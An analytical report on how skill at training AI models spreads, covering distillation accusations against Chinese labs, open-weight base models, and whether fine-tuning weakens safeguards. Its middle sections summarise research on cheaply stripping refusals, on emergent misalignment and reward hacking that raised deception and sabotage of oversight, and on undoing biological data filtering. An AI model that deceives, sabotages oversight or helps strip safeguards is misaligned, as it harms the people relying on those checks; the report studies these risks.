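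Frontier labs publish much less than they used to. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's. They thought improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Open projects have filled some of the gap. OpenThoughts-Agent publishes data and recipes for training agents, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) releases its training data as well as its weights. Other teams can use the data to repeat an experiment and find out which ingredient mattered.

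Building a model from a published recipe still takes a lot of work. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They therefore can't simply copy what worked elsewhere. Experience also spreads when people move, as it did when Thomson Reuters bought Safe Sign. But staff moves don't always help the smaller organisation. Researchers leave OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer, but many more experienced academics move to companies that have the computing power universities lack.

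Training vendors spread the skill less fully, because a customer that relies on Fireworks AI's visiting researchers or on Tinker may end up with a good model but be unable to train the next one alone. Harvey's four new models in November show that it can repeat the process, but it built that process on Fireworks AI's training system.

Coding agents can have some of the same knowledge. A small Qwen model learned routine post-training from RSI-Dojo's records of other agents' work. The AI Wire reports that coding agents now use Hugging Face directly. Claude Code made 67.8% of the agents' requests in April, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. These swings suggest that a few heavy users dominate the traffic. The figures also include agents that only download models, so they don't show how often agents train them.

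### The distillation dispute

Distillation can make a lab look more skilled than it is, because the student model gets much of its ability from the teacher. Frontier labs routinely distill their own models but object when competitors distill them without permission.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through companies that resell access from large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

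According to Anthropic, the labs wanted more than finished answers. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind completed responses and grade answers against a rubric to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Moonshot targeted coding, tool use and computer use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

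Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from network addresses, account details and other companies' observations. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. These claims are detailed, but outsiders can't inspect the logs behind them. Anthropic also used these claims to argue for controls on chip exports to China, which it already supported. It said the labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges can't establish that.

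In a June letter that Reuters obtained, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang say Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment.

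The US government joined in the accusations after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The next day, Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*) reported that researchers said there was no evidence for this, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

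On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted on the allegations (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

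The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Those who answer the charge of theft by saying that everyone distils aren't denying that the exchanges took place. Evidence of millions of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved a model. By October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

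Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would have yielded roughly 1.2 billion tokens. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model takes about 4 billion tokens, so MiniMax's total would have been large enough to matter. DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of its progress, although grades and reasoning can be more useful per token than ordinary text.

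How much distillation could matter depends on the task and the size of the student model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the student scored 72.6% in competition mathematics, compared with R1's 79.8%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation lets a lab use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The lab would still have to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning. If that is right, distillation explains part of the short lag, but the labs that caught up also had to be good at building models.

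### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how far such abilities should spread. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute:

performance = A(H(i))

The function H gives the number of computing operations a budget buys, and A gives the model performance those operations produce. Both rise as chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. Each year, a given level of performance therefore costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

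Suppose a frontier lab spends $100 million on a training run, a software company $1 million and a university group $10,000. Suppose also that training a certain ability into a model costs $100 million at first, and that the cost falls tenfold every two years.

| Year | Cost of the ability | Who can afford to train it | What the lab's $100 million buys, at year 0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | Lab | $100 million |
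| 2 | $10 million | Lab | $1 billion |
| 4 | $1 million | Lab and software company | $10 billion |
| 6 | $100,000 | Lab and software company | $100 billion |
| 8 | $10,000 | All three | $1 trillion |

The software company gets the ability after four years, but by then the lab can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The lab always has 100 times as much effective compute as the company. If the lab also raises its spending tenfold, its advantage grows to 1,000 times, but the company still gets the original ability in year 4. So more organisations can gain an ability even while they fall further behind the frontier.

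The assumed price fall is consistent with Pilz and colleagues' examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is about a 14-fold fall every two years. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. OpenAI's spending rose, however, with GPT-4 reportedly costing up to $100 million, about 22 times as much as GPT-3.

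GPT-3's history also suggests that price is not the only obstacle. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, published in 2022 by the research group Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier concluded that what most held back other developers of models like GPT-3 was a lack of computing power, followed by difficulty finding people with the right machine-learning and engineering skills. The software company in the table would need such people by year 4, as well as $1 million.

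The basic model also assumes that all developers share improvements equally and that nobody can use an ability without training the model themselves. The first assumption overstates small developers' progress, since frontier labs keep many of their improvements secret. The second now matters more. In the example, the software company waits four years, but it can already download an open-weight model that is only about four months behind the frontier. It therefore gets the ability long before it could afford to build the model, and without any model-building skill.

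Pilz and colleagues expected small developers to specialise, and thought they could catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once a model reads the date on a claim form correctly 99.9% of the time, a better one is hardly worth having. This fits the success of small models at jobs such as checking invoices. However, the paper's example of a specialised model that outperformed GPT-4 was BloombergGPT, which GPT-4 had already overtaken.

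### Public and community builders

Cheaper training has helped some builders with no commercial reason to compete with frontier labs. A Swiss public consortium trained a national language model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The consortium needed the skill to build a model from scratch, which neither Harvey nor Thomson Reuters has needed, and machines that few public bodies have. Releases as open as Apertus are rare. Mozilla compared 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

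Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It has recordings that frontier labs lack, along with the trust of the people who made them, and its licence is written to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Mozilla describes these cases in an introductory letter without test results, so they are better evidence of who is building models than of how well the models work.

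Governments are also paying companies to build models. In mid-2025 South Korea chose five organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to develop competitive national models. Hugging Face reports that three Korean models were trending on its site simultaneously in February 2026. Trending measures attention, but three serious releases from one mid-sized country suggest that money and national commitment can still create new model builders.

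Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, according to Epoch AI. Ai2 is one of the most open builders, but it too drew on the abilities of other models, through distillation.

### Which skills have spread

Running an open-weight model is now an ordinary skill among developers. Fine-tuning a small one for a narrow job has also spread widely, and agents can do much of it cheaply, though there is less evidence that ordinary companies do it often. A much smaller group can use reinforcement learning to train a very large base model in its own product. Most of the known members of this group, such as Harvey and Cursor, specialise in software and had money, outside help or both.

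Lambert thinks complete post-training is moving out of reach, and compares it to pre-training at the beginning of 2023. The recipes have become longer and more expensive. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT needed three stages: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In 2025, DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the process. Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each field and then distil them into one general model.

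This last recipe helps explain why post-training can become both more and less accessible. A legal software company needs only one specialist model, while a lab that wants a complete general model has to train many specialists and then combine them without losing what each has learned. The lab may also have to monitor its models' reasoning. Lambert cites OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it spends running the monitored models. Lambert, who has worked on several open models, including Olmo 3, thinks open developers could overcome these obstacles with a lot of funding and commitment.

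Almost everyone else depends on a few suppliers for new base models. Thomson was built on Qwen, and Tenet and Composer 2 on versions of Kimi. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes large Chinese models as crucial for American start-ups that want to train their own, and The AI Wire reports that most American open releases above 100 billion parameters this year build on Chinese ones. Some Chinese labs also depend on each other for base models. People in the industry told AI Proem, for *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, that DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier and the others catch up through post-training.

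Developers of open-weight models can change their minds about releasing them. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Meta had turned away from open weights but returned to them in August. A team like Harvey's could quickly switch to another base model, but only if someone was still releasing a good one. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. That is more than 12 times Thomson Reuters' own estimate for adapting Qwen, which may itself be inflated. If every developer of large open-weight models stopped releasing them, the companies that adapt them would keep their data, tests and training skills, but few could afford to build the next base model themselves.

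## Does customisation weaken safeguards or add dangerous abilities?

A company that can adapt an open-weight model to its own work can also change how the model handles dangerous requests. Researchers have repeatedly shown that harmless training can weaken a model's refusals by accident, that users can remove them on purpose, and that both are cheap. Training on specialised data might also teach a model dangerous abilities, but researchers have found much less evidence of this in language models. Small biological models are a more worrying case.

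### Safety lost by accident

During post-training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so later fine-tuning can disturb what it learned. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got the worst score. The last row comes from a separate experiment with openly harmful training examples.

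| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken safeguards through catastrophic forgetting, or because training a model to be helpful makes it more likely to comply with any request. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

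These models are long out of date, but the problem has persisted. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety training, and points out that filters for toxic text can't catch such examples. The size of the effect varies a great deal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised harmful responses by only 6.51% in models that use all their parameters for every token. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the effect also depends on which harmless examples are used.

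A company can inherit weakened safeguards by using someone else's fine-tuned model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk and examines 14 models from two small families on Hugging Face. The sample deliberately includes models their makers intended to be unsafe, so it can't show how common weakened safeguards are among public models.

For the imaginary insurer, the risk depends on who uses the model. A model that talks to customers has far more opportunity to give dangerous advice than one that only extracts dates from claims. The insurer can check whether training weakened the safeguards by running the same harmful requests before and after, which costs little compared with the rest of the project.

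### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about harming people or taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

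The training data need not involve code. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. All eight sets caused broad misbehaviour, while matching sets of good advice did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and someone skimming the training data is more likely to miss them.

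Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training. They found a pattern associated with toxic characters in the original training text. Strengthening this pattern made the normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. This suggests that the model learned from the bad examples to act like an untrustworthy character, as well as to make particular mistakes.

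These experiments used far worse data than most companies would, though an insurer's old files also contain bad decisions. The damage depended on the share of wrong answers in the mixture. When Wang and colleagues trained on human-written text, broad misbehaviour appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In their reinforcement learning tests, rewarding bad advice caused broad misbehaviour, while reward hacking on real coding tasks had a narrower effect, increasing deception and sabotage of oversight. Companies such as Harvey and Cursor rely on reinforcement learning, so they have an extra reason to look for reward hacking.

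### Does the effect replicate?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, scored both from 0 to 10 for good behaviour on 240 prompts, and calculated:

effect = score after secure code − score after insecure code

The subtraction removes the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the other wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

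GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one run. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other, and Qwen3-235B lost a little over one point each time. Both models have more than 200 billion parameters, as do the base models of Thomson and Tenet, so the low overall count is little reassurance for companies at the top of this field.

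Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the effect. In five of the seven affected runs, the last safe version had learned at least 90% of the task, though "safe" here means only that the test found no statistically significant effect, which doesn't prove there was none. On medical data, early stopping worked in 67% of cases. The method helps only teams that test for broad misbehaviour during training.

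Other studies report very different rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data misbehaved in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of answers respectively. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models that found a rate well under 1%. Much of the difference may come from how misbehaviour was measured. Betley and colleagues got about 20% on eight questions picked for interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

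Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that a single rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show which kind has increased, and can make lost ability look like bad intent. They tested 8 open-weight models on 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways.

Repair may also be less reliable than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 good examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that misbehaviour disappeared almost at once, but attributes most of this rapid recovery to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, further training could make the models misbehave and recover repeatedly. The effect is real in some large models, but nobody can yet predict from a company's dataset whether its model will show it.

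### Removing refusals on purpose

Deliberate removal of safeguards is much easier to predict. Qi and colleagues paid less than $0.20 to train a model on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI's screening did not stop them. A company that hosts a model can improve its screening or close an account, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once someone has downloaded it.

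In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining could remove the safeguards of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, before its release. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities, so the refusals offered almost no protection against someone willing to retrain it.

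The spread of model-building skill makes less difference to safeguards than one might expect, because one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for people without that skill to use. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

How dangerous a model is when it answers every question depends on its knowledge and abilities. Wallace and colleagues therefore also tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Harvey is a legitimate organisation with roughly those resources.

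OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist biology data. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

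Much of the gain came from browsing and from removing refusals. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the original model had not refused the test tasks and the retrained one seldom found anything useful online. Training on 264 practice challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. Without hints, every model failed all the simulated network attacks. They failed mostly because of poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more security data would not fix.

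OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it did not retrain the competing models as it had retrained gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. It may still have underestimated the danger, because the training sets were fairly small, the harness was simple, and it did not try adding back the hazardous text it had removed from the pre-training data.

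Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. Ten releases that each raise a hazard score by three points would together raise it by 30, even if none looked important by itself. Their results are from August 2025, and companies now adapt far stronger base models. Specialised training added little to one model in the study, but it might do more for a model that can already work through a long task.

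### Filtering the pre-training data

A more durable safeguard is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the base model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Software searched each document for words linked to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two such words, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A less strict filter sent some of these documents to a small classifier for a further check. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

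The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, but about as well on everything else the team tested. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a different safeguard that the team had added after pre-training. The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pre-training.

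This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' pre-training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues think data would be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

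Filtering also gave no protection when the hazardous information was in the prompt, as it would be after a web search, because the model could use it without having to remember it. Adding the rival safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

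Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Researchers are also trying to train models against unwanted knowledge during pre-training. *DETER* (2026) finds that this works better when combined with filtering, but the result comes from a model with only 113 million parameters. Whoever trains the base model has to apply all these methods, since a company that adapts the model can't change the data it was originally trained on.

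### Biological design models

Specialised biological models learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. They might help an expert make something new, whereas a chatbot might help a novice repeat what experts already know how to do. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. They also have great value for medicine, because the same ability to predict how a protein will behave can help researchers design drugs and vaccines.

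Developers of biological AI models usually release the weights, and some have relied on filtering the training data for safety. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded large groups of viruses. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well such filtering works. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations.

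Filtering mainly affected performance on viral proteins. As the filtered models grew, they made 99% of the usual improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. However, filtering was easy to undo, because training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models. A shortage of data might protect a language model from such retraining, but it offers little protection here because most of the relevant protein data is public.

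An attacker might be able to train a model without starting from somebody else's. By the rule of thumb for training compute, one pass over 315 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the prices and chip speeds that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that would cost about $19,000, a small fraction of the price of Thomson's final run. In this field, unlike in general language models, a small group can afford to build a competitive model as well as adapt one. The group would still need people with the skill to train it, and the model would only make predictions, which someone would have to test in a laboratory.

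Several organisations try to rank these tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows an earlier Global Risk Index, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index rates tools on how much they could help with misuse, how mature they are and how easily people can get them. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the finalist tools. Withholding the names avoids directing attackers to the tools, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

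The indexes rate potential, and there is little evidence so far of how these tools would affect an actual attack. Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet connects their scores to biological risk. NTI, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, found only "steady, incremental progress" among biological AI tools in its spring 2026 review. General AI agents may matter more, because they can run specialised tools for people who couldn't use them alone. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, focuses on this combination.

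### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on how much chatbots help in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

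Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was far from significant. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills that people learn by watching and practising.

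So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, and they say their result is not a worst-case estimate. The trial tested novices using general models from mid-2025. An experienced biologist with a design model, or a novice with a current agent, might get much more help.

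### How much does wider skill add?

This evidence can be read to mean that the spread of model-building skill adds little danger. Even OpenAI's researchers, with a large budget, mostly failed to make gpt-oss outperform o3. An attacker who can get answers from a frontier model has little reason to spend months improving a weaker one. The novices' trouble in the laboratory also suggests that better answers would not be enough anyway.

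The opposite reading is that open-weight models can be dangerous without matching the frontier, because people can run them on private machines where nobody else sees their requests. By contrast, Anthropic could trace the accounts it accused of distillation because their requests passed through its systems. If the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months, a dangerous ability that frontier labs restrict with refusals and monitoring could soon be available without either.

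The disagreement comes down to a subtraction:

added ability = what a person can do with the modified model − what the same person can do without it

The second term includes hosted frontier models, but only as far as their safeguards allow. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who gets around the safeguards, which makes the difference small or negative. If the safeguards on hosted models work well, the fair comparison is with a model that refuses, and gpt-oss adds more to what an attacker can do than their results suggest. Better safeguards at the frontier labs would therefore increase how much unguarded open-weight models add.

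A better trial could measure both effects. Each participant would get a hosted frontier model with its safeguards on, a modified open-weight model, or only the internet, and all would attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The trial should include trained biologists and give some participants agents that can run design tools. At the completion rates that Hong and colleagues saw, it would need about 400 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

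If the modified model helped no more than the guarded one, the first reading would gain a lot of support. If it helped much more, the loss of refusals and monitoring would be a serious drawback of open weights. Researchers would also have to repeat worst-case training on each major open-weight release, because a result for one base model is weak evidence about the next. Outside testers should do some of this work, since a model's developer has a stake in releasing it.

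## Who can still control what gets built?

Several organisations handle a specialised model before it reaches its users. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence, Fireworks AI supplied the training system, a provider supplied the chips, and Harvey put the result, Tenet, into a product for lawyers. Any of them could have refused, but such organisations differ widely in how much they know about a model's purpose and how easily a determined builder can bypass them.

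### The publisher of the base weights

A publisher has most of its control over a model before release. It can filter the training data, retrain the model to see how dangerous it could become, delay the release or keep the weights private. After release, nobody can recall the weights (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), and the publisher can't see who is changing them.

A company that hosts its own models keeps much more control over them than one that publishes the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer worldwide because it couldn't check each user's nationality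 in real time. A similar order to a publisher of open weights might stop its next release, but every existing copy would still work.

Builders who need a very large base model can't easily avoid this control point, because so few developers publish one. But some of those developers are outside Western governments' jurisdiction. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it but not what it may publish. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that an American lab had found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimated that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost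 a few thousand dollars in computing. Beijing could stop such releases, and has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### What licences can enforce

Moonshot's licences have become stricter. For Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, Moonshot asked only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks such licences, quotes a clause from the Kimi K3 licence under which a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The company must do so before any commercial use of the model or its derivatives.

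Harvey easily meets the revenue condition, with annualised revenue above $350 million according to The Next Web. It is less clear whether Harvey runs a "Model as a Service" business. Its customers buy research and drafting tools, and Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope* interprets the clause as aimed at cloud companies that resell the model itself. If that interpretation is right, Harvey could use Tenet freely, but a cloud company that hosted it might need an agreement and could pass on the cost. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of revenue in some of these deals.

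Hosts can add their own terms. Databricks forbids customers to use the Kimi models it offers, or their outputs, to build anything that competes with them. Mistral's licence for its coding model Devstral 2 grants no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and the same restriction applies to modified versions.

Licence terms do more to help publishers earn money than to prevent misuse. They work on companies that have revenue and a reputation to lose, but someone planning a crime will ignore them. Even when a company breaches a licence, the publisher may never learn of it, because the company can rename the model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

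### Training services, chips and clouds

A training service is best placed to see how a customer is changing a model. It knows who the customer is, processes the training data and can often see what the rewards encourage. It could also test which requests each model refuses before and after training, which would catch more than screening the data does. But law firms and banks may not want a supplier examining their models and files. Builders can also avoid the service by renting chips and running free software, which coding agents have made easier.

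Chip and cloud suppliers know who is paying, for how many chips and for how long, but usually not what the chips are computing. They can still notice a frontier training run from its size and length. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for nearly six months. Thomson Reuters' final run was far smaller and shorter. A reporting rule strict enough to cover that run would presumably also cover a lot of ordinary scientific and commercial computing, and it still wouldn't cover someone removing a model's refusals on a single machine.

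The US government has concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and began requiring licences for five more countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the rules as limits on remote access to advanced chips. The rules could slow the Chinese labs that train base models, which would eventually leave American companies with fewer good models to adapt, but they can't affect anyone who adapts a model that is already public.

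### The company that deploys the model

The company deploying a model knows how people use it, and regulators can usually find that company. The EU's AI Act relies on this for its rules on high-risk uses, which apply no matter how little training a model has had. Suppose the insurer adapts its claims model to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 says a system that makes a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" even if a person makes the final decision.

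The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the rules may require a system's original provider to help with compliance when a customer modifies it for a high-risk use. The paper calls for clearer limits on that help.

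### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. But the Act does not say when somebody who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives its answer. A downstream modifier, an organisation that changes a model which another organisation trained, becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is:

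compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

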